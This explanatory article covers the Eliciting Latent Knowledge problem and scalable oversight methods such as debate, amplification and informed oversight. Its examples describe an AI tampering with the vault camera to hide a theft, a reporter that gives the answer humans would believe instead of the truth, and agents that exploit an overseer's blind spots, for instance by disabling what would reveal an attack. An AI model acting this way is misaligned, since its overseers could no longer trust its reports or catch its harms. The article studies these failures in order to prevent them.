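# Training reporters against humans who have been helped by AI to understand the predictor's world model

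## The problem: getting a prediction model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It arises when a machine-learning model has learned facts about the world that its human overseers cannot observe. These facts are latent in that they shape the model's outputs without appearing in them. The task is to train the model to answer ordinary questions about these facts truthfully. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in this form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory. When ARC published the report, it described the core difficulty as finding the mapping from an AI's picture of the world to a human's. Several remedies in the report try to improve the human answers the model trains on, for example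 by giving the humans AI help.

### The SmartVault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators (the moving parts the system controls). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so the owner hands the job to an AI system.

The predictor is the central part of that system. It takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans judge whether the outcomes in such forecasts look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast gets the best rating.

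Humans can follow some of these sequences from start to finish, but many are far too complicated, and humans can judge those only by the forecast image. Suppose that under one plan a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real diamond. The forecast for this plan looks just like the forecast for a plan that keeps the diamond safe, so the search doesn't rank the safe plan any higher. If fooling the camera is easier than stopping the thief, the search may well select a plan that fools the camera.

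Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but they warn that this may stop working against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They want a method that works whether or not adding sensors does. Even a human inspector who visits the vault is a sensor, since the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself. They also think there is something unstable about the owner having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

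Their alternative starts from the predictor. Once the screen is up, the camera image depends on the screen rather than the diamond, so a predictor that represented the theft but not the screen would forecast an empty pedestal. A correct forecast therefore suggests that the predictor's internal state represents the tampering. One correct forecast is weak evidence, because a predictor that represented neither the theft nor the screen would also forecast a diamond. Accuracy over many plans, including those where the screen goes up late or slips out of place, is stronger evidence, because a predictor must somehow keep track of screens to get all of these right.

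Christiano and colleagues don't formally define what it means for a model to "know" a fact, but they list signs that would together be strong evidence that it does. Two of these signs concern the model's internals. Some feature of its computation reliably varies with the fact, and the model predicts better because of that link.

### The reporter and how it learns

The reporter is an added part of the model that answers questions about what the predictor has inferred. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor working in two stages, first inferring what is happening, then turning the result into a video. The reporter branches off after the first stage. It takes a question in ordinary language and the predictor's internal state, and returns an answer. If the humans ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and the answer is "no", they can reject the plan without understanding how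 the theft would have worked.

Training the reporter requires a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. Each training step uses a recorded episode, with video from before the actions, the actions, and video from afterwards. A human who has seen the whole episode asks a question that they believe has an unambiguous answer. The predictor processes the same episode and produces an internal state describing what it infers happened, and the reporter answers the question from that state. The human then scores the answer, giving zero to a good one and a positive number to a bad one. Gradient descent adjusts the reporter's parameters in small steps to lower its average score.

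This loss depends on the truth about the diamond only through the human's opinion of it, so the choice of training episodes is crucial. The simplest strategy, which Christiano and colleagues treat as the baseline, is to use only episodes that humans fully understand. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that anyone watching the video would notice an attempt at tampering. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer well on these easy episodes will still answer truthfully when a much stronger AI makes the plans. This is reasonable because the predictor already has a model of the situation, and translating that model into words may be the most natural way to answer.

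### Bayes nets as a test case

To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues picture the inside of the predictor as a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it, and together these distributions fix the probability of every combination of values. A variable can stand for something as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on one wire. Inference means working out the probable values of the unseen variables from the observed ones, and it can be very hard in a large net.

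In this picture, the predictor sets the variables for the first part of the video and the actions to their observed values. It then infers the rest, which gives a forecast for the second part of the video. The humans who label the training data also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. They see both parts of the video and the actions, infer the values of their own variables, and use the relevant ones to answer the question.

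Real networks are not this tidy, as the authors acknowledge. A trained model will probably mix shortcuts, separate models for separate situations, deduction and methods that nobody has thought of. But they argue that a counterexample only has to be possible. A predictor could use Bayes net inference for some part of the world, and a sound training method should still work if it does. They also think that realistic predictors will do something like Bayes net inference among other things, and they report that similar counterexamples defeated their proposals in the other simple test cases they tried. Messiness might change the size of model at which the trouble begins, but they doubt that it would make an honest reporter easier to train. This argument is convincing if the goal is a method that never fails, but it provides much less evidence about how often the baseline would fail on the models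 that people actually build.

### Two reporters, one theft

In the theft with the screen, the vault carries out a long sequence of actions that no human can follow. Meanwhile, a thief puts the screen in front of the camera, drops the diamond into a pack and leaves. The predictor infers all of this and predicts a camera image of the diamond on its pedestal. A human then asks whether the diamond is still in the room.

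The human's net contains a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net has one variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point, but no variable for the diamond's location.

The designers want the reporter to be the direct translator. It searches the predictor's points for the diamond and finds it inside the thief's pack. It then sets the human's location variable to match and answers "no".

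The human simulator instead takes from the predictor only what a human would have seen: the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast for the second part. It then reasons from that evidence as a human would. The video shows a diamond and the actions mean nothing to a human, so a human would conclude that the diamond is most likely in the vault. The simulator therefore answers "yes", which is wrong. It need not be trying to please or deceive anyone, since it only works out what a person would conclude.

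Christiano and colleagues also give an exact version, set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor's internal state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. Humans in this world see only the total count of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the counts in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that moves diagonally. Asked for the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time, the two reporters compute:

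Direct translator: Σc P(c) · [object in c]

Human simulator: Σc P(c) · Σh H(h | counts(c)) · [object in h]

Here c runs over the grid histories, and P(c) is the predictor's probability for each. h runs over the histories of objects that a human might imagine, and H is the probability the human gives to h after seeing the counts that c would produce. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The direct translator looks for the object's cell pattern in the predictor's own histories. The human simulator uses those histories only through the counts they would produce, so nothing else the predictor has worked out affects its answer.

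### Why training cannot tell them apart

In the training set, a weak AI runs the vault. In one episode, a thief clumsily holds up a screen in full view of the camera and takes the diamond. The human sees this and correctly believes that the diamond is gone. The direct translator answers "no" because the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers "no" because the human believes it is gone. Both reporters therefore get zero loss. The same holds for every other episode that the humans understand, so the loss does not steer gradient descent toward either reporter. Which one training produces depends on features of the training process that the labels do not control.

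Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If the humans make systematic errors, the human simulator copies them and scores better than the direct translator, whose correct answers are marked wrong. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside. They see several plausible ways to reduce or tolerate errors, and point out that the baseline can fail even with perfect labels.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises both points. It calls an agent honest if the agent reports the value it considers most probable, and robustly capable if it does as well as possible on its training objective however circumstances change. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn, every robustly capable agent ends up reproducing the evaluator's judgement. A second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes no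 mistakes in training but would make some outside it, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce either an honest agent or one that reproduces the evaluator's judgement.

The word "may" is important because the second theorem establishes a risk without giving its probability. Friedl and colleagues assume that the humans and the agent share the same set of variables, so the risk is present even without the mismatch between two Bayes nets that makes ARC's version hard. The theorem does not rule out a method that looks at more than behaviour and so has grounds for favouring one agent over another. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under a range of stricter and looser oversight, still explains the problem using the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator.

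### What counts as a failure

Christiano and colleagues judge proposals with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case in which it might fail, filling in only the details that matter, and the builder names the reporter that ought to emerge in that case. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that could emerge instead. The builder can demand more detail and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would produce the good reporter. If the builder can show neither, they need a new strategy.

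One plausible story of how a method could fail is enough to reject it. Christiano explained this approach in an earlier post, *My research methodology*, where he rejects an algorithm once he can tell a story of how it fails that is consistent with everything he knows about the world, even if he is far from sure that the story will come true. The standard is this strict because a method that works on AI systems of about human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. Working this way also lets researchers test many ideas on paper in the time that a single experiment would take. Christiano puts the chance that some method can meet the standard at perhaps 50%, according to the 2021 report.

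A solution must also be competitive, meaning it can use only a little more computation than training the same model without safety measures. The finished model should run about as fast as the unsafe one and predict about as well. Without this condition, a builder could win with a method that uses unlimited computation, which would be of little use when somebody else can build the unsafe system with less.

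The breaker has obligations too. A bad answer counts as a counterexample only if it meets three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms involved.
- The answer is clearly wrong. The question should concern something concrete that a human can easily grasp, and the case should not be a borderline one. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake qualifies. Replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not.
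- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The usual sign is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

These conditions keep the problem narrow. The reporter doesn't have to explain unfamiliar physics or settle what makes a diamond the same diamond, and a debatable answer to a debatable question doesn't count as a failure. People judge what does count. Christiano and colleagues admit that relying on human judgement is unsatisfying, but argue that the failures found so far are too blatant for this to matter.

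The human simulator's "yes" is blatant in this way. A predictor that can forecast how people talk about diamonds and rooms understands the question, the diamond is plainly in the thief's pack, and the predictor forecast an intact image by tracking the screen. The baseline therefore fails. Its labels could not separate the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues next looked for labels that could.

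## How to train a reporter on labels from humans helped by AI

In the baseline, every label came from someone who had seen only the video and the list of actions. Christiano and colleagues first tried changing who does the labelling. A trusted person works the vault's actuators by hand, tries to fool observers, and then answers the questions about what happened. This operator has an advantage over any observer because they chose the actions for their effects. For example, if they hacked the camera, they already know it was hacked and don't have to work that out from the footage.

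Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to take the diamond. An observer who studies the same footage and actions happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer therefore answers that the diamond is still there. The operator labels the diamond as gone, so this reporter incurs a loss. The direct translator finds the theft in the predictor's internal state and incurs no loss, so these labels separate the two reporters.

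The operator will sometimes fool the predictor too. The direct translator then repeats the predictor's mistake and also loses points. Christiano and colleagues accept this because the direct translator still doesn't lose points for overlooking information the predictor has.

### Why the operator's own knowledge is not enough

The observer missed vulnerability 9 but would have understood it at once if the operator had explained the plan. They have the same knowledge, and the operator just focused on the relevant part of it. A reporter could therefore match the operator's labels by simulating an unusually thorough observer, who checks for signs of all hundred vulnerabilities and so finds number 9.

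The bad reporter can't be expected to draw every conclusion that follows from human knowledge. For example, if the operator writes a text and encrypts it, an observer with the same knowledge could need exponentially long to recover it. Christiano and colleagues therefore have the bad reporter use best-effort inference, which means drawing the most accurate conclusions it can from human knowledge with the computation it has. They argue that this is enough to match the direct translator on every training episode. If the predictor correctly forecasts normal footage after an attack through vulnerability 9, it must have identified the vulnerability, so a reporter that puts as much effort into inference should identify it too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the direct translator will also fail to report the theft. The argument assumes that the reporter has enough computation for this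 much inference, which is a separate question.

The two reporters give different answers once a superhuman AI runs the vault. The AI might use a fact about transistors that no human knows to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. A human operator could carry out such an attack only by accident, and would then be as surprised as the observer, so the training set contains no correctly labelled examples of it. The best-effort reporter misses the tampering, while the direct translator reports it. Hiring operators with different expertise and letting each label the cases they understand would widen the range of labelled cases, but only to those that people can already understand.

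### The procedure with AI assistants

The next proposal is to extend what people know. Christiano and colleagues use the term "doing science" for all the ordinary ways in which people improve their picture of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment, and they want AI assistants to speed this up. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Appoint a trusted operator, who will label each episode from their knowledge of their own plan.
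2. Use AI assistants to extend the operator's understanding as far as the budget allows.
3. Have the assisted operator devise and carry out plans that no unaided human could follow, and answer questions about each one.
4. Train the reporter to give those answers from the predictor's internal state.

In the vault, the assistants might discover the fact about transistors and teach it to the operator. The operator could then design an attack that corrupts the camera's memory, remove the diamond while the camera still shows it, and label the diamond as gone. Christiano and colleagues add that, in practice, this procedure could produce an aligned AI that would run the vault in the operator's place.

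Asking each reporter whether the diamond is still in the vault shows the effect on training most clearly. The diamond is gone in all three episodes below.

| Episode | Operator's label | Simulator of the observer | Best-effort inference with unaided human knowledge | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief holds up a screen in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| The operator exploits vulnerability 9 | No | Yes | No | No |
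| The assisted operator corrupts the camera's memory | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The third episode rules out every reporter that reasons only from what unaided humans know, however much computation it uses, because even perfect inference from that knowledge would not reveal the attack. The episode does not rule out a reporter that has learned the operator's new knowledge and reasons from that. This reporter simulates the assisted human, and it is ARC's counterexample to the whole strategy.

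Whether training removes the unaided reporter also depends on the mix of episodes. If a fraction f of them are like the third one and a wrong answer costs 1, the unaided reporter has an average loss of f, while the direct translator has a loss of zero if the labels are correct. With one such episode in a thousand, the difference is 0.001, and a similar share of labelling mistakes could cancel it. Some of the incomprehensible plans should also leave the diamond where it is. Otherwise a reporter could do well by answering "no" whenever an unaided human wouldn't understand the actions.

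### Keeping the assistants honest

If an assistant understands more than the operator does, it could also mislead them. Three proposals try to prevent this by breaking a hard task into smaller and smaller parts until a human can check the smallest ones directly.

The first is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes as a game between two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. If one debater claims that a plan leaves the diamond safe, the other can point to the step that opens a trapdoor, and the dispute narrows to something the judge can check. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that the best strategy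 for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also give a theoretical reason to think that debate could help a weak judge settle harder problems. A judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, a manageable number of steps) can directly check answers only to problems in the class NP. With perfect play in a debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. In a small trial, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier acting as judge, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

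Iterated amplification builds up the assistant and its training signal together. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested a version in which a human breaks a question too hard to answer alone into subquestions. Copies of the current model answer these, the human combines the results, and the model trains to predict the combined answer. At first the model's answers are random, so the human can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns those, which lets the human answer slightly harder ones, and so on. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human. The safeguard is that the model learns what counts as a good answer only from how the human splits questions and combines answers.

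Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to judging results. In reward modelling, a model learns from a user's feedback to predict how much the user will like an outcome, and an agent trains to get high ratings from that model. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose that an agent trained this way should then help the user evaluate the next agent, which works on a harder task and in turn helps evaluate the one after that. The chain depends on evaluation being easier than doing the task. Leike and colleagues note that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as producing it. Whether the diamond is still in the vault is such a question. They suggest requiring an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

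Christiano and colleagues assume that such techniques succeed, meaning that the assistants do science and describe the results as honestly as their abilities and resources allow. Christiano had already studied the obstacles to debate and amplification, and he considered the most severe difficulties to be those that remain even if the assistants are honest. The assumption makes sense for isolating those difficulties, but anyone who wants to run the procedure takes the risk that it is false. The original papers offer little evidence for it. The amplification experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph, and used a hard-coded algorithm in place of the human. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei say that the results give no evidence about whether people can break up real tasks. Irving and colleagues point out that debate also needs evidence that cannot itself be a lie,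 and that debating a coin flip is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the vault, the camera image is what an attacker would fake, so a debate about the diamond has to rely on other evidence, such as how the plan works or what the predictor has inferred.

### What kind of help to give, and when

Christiano and colleagues do not specify exactly how AI helps the humans because they expect their counterexample to defeat every version of the help. The details still affect how many correct labels the procedure yields and what they cost.

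The simplest arrangement is for the AI assistants to teach the operator once, before labelling begins. They teach general facts, such as how transistors fail, and the operator then labels alone. One round of teaching therefore helps with every label. But a person can retain only so much, and general knowledge may not be enough to determine what happened in a particular episode.

Giving the human fresh help with each question avoids both limits. Debate and amplification suit this because they handle one question at a time and can work on material too large for anyone to read. Debaters can reveal only the relevant part, and in amplification the human can look at small pieces as needed. But every label now requires a debate or a set of subquestions. Training a model to stand in for the human can save human time. Irving and colleagues suggest a model that predicts the judge's verdicts, and the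 amplification experiments used one that imitates how the human splits questions and combines answers. Any consistent flaw in the imitation then ends up in the labels.

The assistants could also look inside the predictor. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a form of debate in which each debater can examine the other's internals with transparency tools, and can win by presenting evidence of problematic thinking. If assistants used such tools on the predictor, they might be able to show the operator signs of an attack that they couldn't have found by studying the camera. This is most promising if the predictor stores the fact simply, for instance in a single neuron that tracks whether the diamond is in the room. Even then, Christiano and colleagues warn, the neuron might instead track whether a human would think the diamond is there, although its connections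 to other neurons could help rule that out. If the fact is a complicated function of the predictor's internals, it becomes easy to find a false interpretation that seems to show the structure people are looking for. The assistants would then need a way to pick out the correct interpretation, which is the problem the reporter was meant to solve.

The operator must also decide when to train the assistants. If their training ends before the predictor's begins, the operator can start labelling at once, but the predictor may learn things the assistants never learned. Christiano and colleagues think joint training is most likely, with the AI helping humans understand the world while gradient descent improves the AI's own understanding. The amplification experiments provide some evidence that a model can learn from a target that keeps changing, at least on toy problems.

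In joint training, the oldest labels come from the least informed operator. Some of them will look wrong by later standards, and keeping them in the training set would reward a reporter for simulating the operator's earlier ignorance. The obvious fix is to relabel them or throw them out, but *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* suggests another use for them. In its method, developers tell the model during training how good the oversight is, and at deployment they ask it to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. Labels of different ages could be tagged with the quality of the oversight that produced them. However, the model might treat "ideal evaluator" as meaning a very well-informed human looking at the same footage, and simulate that human.

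The team must also decide whether to label every case or only those where the operator is confident. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities, so a judge who had learned little could report low confidence. A labelling team could do the same and keep only the answers above some confidence threshold. This works if the judges are well calibrated, since a threshold won't remove answers that are confidently wrong. But the threshold would also tend to remove the cases that people can't judge without help, which are the ones the strategy is meant to label. Christiano and colleagues would train some reporters on cautious labels and others on cases that are as hard as possible for a bad reporter. They would also keep some of the training data away from the predictor, so that it can't infer with certainty what the human evaluators are capable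 of.

### When the labels are wrong

Labelling errors matter more here than in most machine learning. Neither reporter can predict an operator's random slips, so on average these hurt both equally. But a systematic error favours the simulator, as the first theorem of Friedl and colleagues implies. For example, the operators might always believe that a certain memory attack has worked, when the camera sometimes recovers and raises the alarm in time to save the diamond. AI help increases the risk of systematic errors in one respect, because the operators label harder cases, and if they all rely on the same assistants, a blind spot in the assistants leads to consistent errors in the labels.

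One remedy Christiano and colleagues suggest is to make the loss more forgiving. To score an answer, the training process generates an alternative and gives the original a loss of 1 only if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative. If the labels are good enough, an honest answer never loses this comparison, so training doesn't reward the reporter for copying a particular person's arbitrary choices. This rule is hard to apply to probabilities. If the reporter gave a 10% chance that the diamond would stay in the room, and it did stay, it is unclear whether that answer was unambiguously worse than 90%. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by having the predictor generate one specific version of events at a time. The reporter can then give a definite answer about each version, and the share of "yes" answers over many versions serves as the probability.

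Another remedy is to train an AI critic to point out ways in which the human's judgement might be mistaken. Many of its caveats will leave the human too unsure to give a label, but this does no harm as long as enough cases remain in which the human is confident and right. Christiano and colleagues expect the critic's task to be fairly easy for a system that can already predict both the truth and what people will conclude, since it can identify where the two differ. They concede that a sufficiently sophisticated critic might be able to make a person doubt anything, and rely on methods like debate and amplification to prevent this.

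The more labels the reporter needs, the lower the error rate has to be for all of them to be correct. For a billion labels without a mistake, Christiano and colleagues suggest an error rate of around one in a billion, which they think may be achievable with realistic care and paranoia. If 10,000 labels were enough, any rate significantly below one in 10,000 would do. The rate for a billion labels would also have to be significantly below one in a billion, because at exactly that rate the set would contain one error on average and have only about a 37% chance of containing none. For a 99% chance of no errors, the rate would have to be about one in 100 billion for the larger set and one in a million for the smaller.

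These figures make it attractive to train the reporter on fewer labels, but some ways of learning faster would backfire. For example, a reporter that shares parameters with the predictor may learn quickly because it can reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour, but this also makes it easier for the reporter to simulate humans. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that an honest reporter will need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where it is complex compared with the predictor. However, if training would favour the direct translator with perfect labels, it would still do so with some small number of errors.

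The last remedy is to reserve extreme care for the labels that matter most, since taking it over every one of a billion labels would probably cost too much. If a few bad labels are enough to make training favour the human simulator, they must have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers in cases where the two reporters disagree. Influence functions, which use the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour, might identify these labels, and the team could then discard them or recheck them more carefully. This requires some situations outside the training set in which the two reporters would give different answers. The assisted operator can supply them if the simulator imitates an unaided human, but if it imitates an assisted human, they would have to involve facts that even the assisted operator doesn't understand.

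## How much of a model's knowledge AI help can pass on to people

AI help improves the labels only as far as it improves the operator's understanding. If the assistants haven't taught the operator a fact, the training set contains no correctly labelled attack that depends on it, so a reporter that simulates the assisted human is never penalized for ignoring it. The understanding gap is the set of facts that the predictor uses but the assisted human still doesn't understand. The strategy works only if nothing in that gap affects the answers to the questions people ask.

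Even a small gap in the operator's understanding can be dangerous. The vault's search procedure picks the highest-rated of many plans, and a reporter that misses one method of tampering will overrate plans that use it. If the operator understands 99% of what the predictor knows about electronics, the search may still settle on a plan that depends on the other 1%, because a theft that exploits this gap can look like a success.

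### What an overseer would have to know

Christiano had worked on this requirement before the ARC report, under the name "informed oversight". The problem arises when an overseer rewards an agent for its actions and the agent knows something about those actions that the overseer doesn't. *Informed oversight*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, gives a reason why this can happen even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. Suppose a strong agent B oversees a weak agent A, and a function U measures how good an output is by B's standards. A produces an output y, and B gives it a reward B(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict any error in it, then A gets the most reward by doing its best for B. If A can predict an error, it may get more by exploiting the error.

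A smarter overseer can still make errors that the agent can predict. For example, an agent that has to write an original story might copy one from an obscure book. The agent's words depend on that book, but even a very good reader would have to search a whole library to find it. Or an agent that is rewarded whenever its overseer sees no attack on a computer network could disable whatever would have revealed an attack. Showing the overseer all the data the agent saw doesn't solve this, because gradient descent may have found patterns in the data that the overseer has not.

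Christiano later tried to define when an overseer is sufficiently well informed, and called this property ascription universality. The overseer is a system that answers questions, such as a person with a team of AI debaters. Roughly, it is universal if it knows everything that any computation up to a certain size could know. To make this precise, he had to define what a computation believes and what it means for an overseer to be better informed than a computation.

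The overseer's beliefs are its answers to questions. A model may not answer questions, or may answer dishonestly, so Christiano counts any belief that a reasonable method would attribute to it. For example, one could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it expects a certain line of play to favour Black. The overseer has to keep up with the beliefs attributed by every such method, provided that the method doesn't do the hard reasoning behind those beliefs itself. This definition suits the vault case, where the predictor doesn't say that the diamond is gone.

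Being better informed can't mean being closer to the truth on every question, because even learning a true fact will shift some opinions in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore defines it from the point of view of a third party, for instance the team that wants to use the vault. Let E stand for the team's expectations, E₁ for the assisted human's and E₂ for those attributed to the predictor. The assisted human dominates the predictor if the following holds for every bounded quantity X and every sufficiently simple piece of information Φ about E₁ and E₂:

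E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

Let X be 1 if the diamond is still in the vault and 0 if it is gone. Suppose the team learns that the assisted human puts the chance that it is still there at 95%, while the predictor's internal state points to 5%. If the equation holds, the team still puts the chance at 95%, because it trusts that the assisted human has already taken into account all the information behind the predictor's estimate. If the predictor's 5% would make the team doubt the assisted human, the equation fails and there is an understanding gap, because the team thinks the predictor's estimate may reflect information the assisted human lacks.

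The definition relies on the team's judgement, so it sets a standard for trust but doesn't guarantee truth. A team that knows no chemistry could be content with an assisted human who overlooks a chemical hazard. The equation also requires the team to trust the assisted human over itself, which isn't reasonable if the team knows relevant facts that the assisted human doesn't. Christiano considered this dependence on a point of view a flaw and hoped somebody would find a definition without it.

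No fixed amount of help can make a person dominate every possible model, so the help has to grow with the model. Christiano was mainly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than the computation they oversee. In the practical version, the assistants also use the model as a hint. For example, debaters could share its weights and activations throughout its training, giving them access to whatever gradient descent had found so far.

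An overseer could know everything that the finished model believes and still miss a danger. Training could find a harmful policy by search and then store only the result in the weights, much like a lookup table, and no reasonable method would attribute a plan to a lookup table. The overseer would therefore need to dominate the whole training process. In the vault example, the operator may need to know how the predictor came to treat certain situations as it does, as well as what it now infers about them.

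### Knowledge that is hard to explain

Some of what a model learns should be easy to pass on. Suppose a model makes good predictions by deducing them from a few assumptions, one of which is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he lies. An overseer who can see the assumptions and the training data can follow the deductions, check that they would have predicted the data, and conclude that the assumptions are probably true. The overseer can then draw the same conclusions as the model.

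A model that predicts by simulation is harder to follow. It might track every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking, when the overseer wants to know about the two people. The overseer can confirm that the simulation predicts well, but still has to work out which arrangements of atoms amount to a person with an opinion. Christiano suggested searching for hypotheses that link the low-level facts to the high-level ones, and keeping those that also explain things people already know. He hoped this search would not be much harder than finding the physics in the first place, since a physics good enough to explain what people observe must already contain part of the link.

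His most difficult example is a procedure that works even though no one has a reason to expect it to. Suppose a model has to forecast whether the stock market will rise today. It sets up a large table with a row and a column for each of many uncertain propositions, where each entry stands for the probability that two of them are both true. Logic and the known facts limit the entries. For example, if propositions 1 and 2 together imply proposition 3, then 1 and 2 can't be true together more often than 1 and 3. From the tables that satisfy these limits, the model picks the one with the largest determinant (a single number computed from all the entries) and reads its forecast from one corner.

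If the forecasts are good, an overseer can learn to trust that corner of the table. The rest of the table also contains beliefs, which may be just as accurate, but nobody has told the overseer which row stands for which proposition or why a large determinant should be related to the truth. There is a mathematical argument for the procedure, but finding it could be much harder than finding the procedure, and Christiano doubts that every good way of reasoning has a clear argument in its favour. He still thought that a careful reasoner might learn to trust the whole table, because a single hypothesis that explains both why the limits make sense and why the forecasts come true can be simpler, and so more probable, than two unrelated ones. He described this as speculative. He was much more worried about opaque computations that simply work than about agents that design new agents, because an overseer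 could at least learn one agent's reasons for trusting another.

The ARC report suggests other forms such knowledge could take. A model might mix its beliefs about the world with habits of thought so closely that nobody can separate them. It might also reason directly from a mass of correlations that captures important regularities but has no hierarchy of parts and wholes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models that reflect reality well but that people don't have the words to discuss. They find it plausible that AI systems will think in fairly familiar ways, but say they don't know enough to be confident.

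### Gradient descent against science

The ARC report's argument for a lasting gap depends on the effort needed to acquire knowledge, and it holds even if people could understand everything the predictor knows. Gradient descent makes whatever changes to the predictor improve its forecasts. People doing science, even with very fast assistants, extend their picture of the world only through changes they understand. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect the two processes to acquire the same knowledge with the same effort, because the individual steps don't correspond. Either process could take less effort to learn a particular fact.

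Gradient descent can therefore plausibly learn some facts with much less computation than it takes to teach them to people. If so, assistants able to teach people everything the predictor knows might take far more computation to train than the predictor itself. This would violate the requirement that a solution be competitive, and a developer who limited computation to stay competitive would have to stop teaching the operator before they had learned everything the predictor knows.

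Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes into which proteins fold. They find it very plausible that training a model to explain why a particular protein folds in a particular way would cost significantly more than training a more powerful future version of AlphaFold. In a more extreme case, the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks on biological data and use their predictions, with people understanding nothing about the networks except that they predict well. The example shows why the argument is believable, but it doesn't show how large the difference in cost would be, because they give no figures for either model.

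As a rough calculation, suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and the developer is willing to use another 10 on safety. Suppose also that discovering and teaching a fact takes three times as much computation as gradient descent used to learn it, and that all facts take about the same amount. Teaching everything the predictor knows would then take 300 units, so 10 units would cover about 3% of it. Even if teaching took the same amount of computation as learning, 10 units would cover only a tenth. With this budget, people will know less than the predictor whenever teaching takes more than a tenth of the computation that learning took.

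This calculation makes the strategy look harder than it is in one respect, because the assistants can share most of their training with the predictor. If the same network does both jobs, the developer has to train the shared knowledge only once, and the extra resources go to turning it into explanations. But the target becomes harder to meet as models grow. Christiano and colleagues would ideally like the extra resources to grow more slowly than the resources used for the predictor. If the predictor took ten times the resources, the developer in the example would then have less than 100 units for safety, although the predictor would probably have learned more that needs explaining.

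The builder, who defends the strategy in ARC's game, could reply that perhaps groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, with similar resources. A good argument for this would undermine the counterexample. Christiano and colleagues accept that such an argument may exist, but can't see how the builder would make it. The breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn about some feature of the world by a certain method, and it isn't clear how the builder would show that these answers contradict one another.

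To win, the builder needs a general method for turning whatever gradient descent has found into something people understand, and the extra work must stay within a limit that holds for every predictor. Universality was an attempt to describe what such a method would achieve. Its most hopeful assumption is that the links between a model's concepts and people's concepts are not much harder to find than the model was. The breaker needs only one plausible example of a fact that takes little work to learn from data and much more to explain.

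Experiments could help a developer judge how much to worry, though they can't prove the builder's general claim. A developer could choose facts that a model has been shown to use, teach them to people by the best available method, and record the computation and human time this took. Repeating this with larger models would show whether the resources needed for teaching grow faster or slower than those needed for training. Faster growth would support ARC's argument in the domain tested, while slower growth would be good news for the strategy there, unless the teaching had covered only the easy facts. The choice of facts is the weak point of any such test, because researchers can list only facts that they already know the model uses.

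In reply to a reader's question, ARC guessed that even with unlimited computation, AI help wouldn't fully solve the problem without a lot of further effort, although the counterexamples would become stranger and less obvious. A developer who can accept a weaker system could more simply train the model to predict what people would predict, and then use science and debate to improve people's predictions. The model would then have no reason to use concepts that people don't have. But it would also lose whatever gradient descent could have learned beyond those concepts, so somebody who trained a model directly on reality could build a more capable system.

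### Forcing the model to use human concepts

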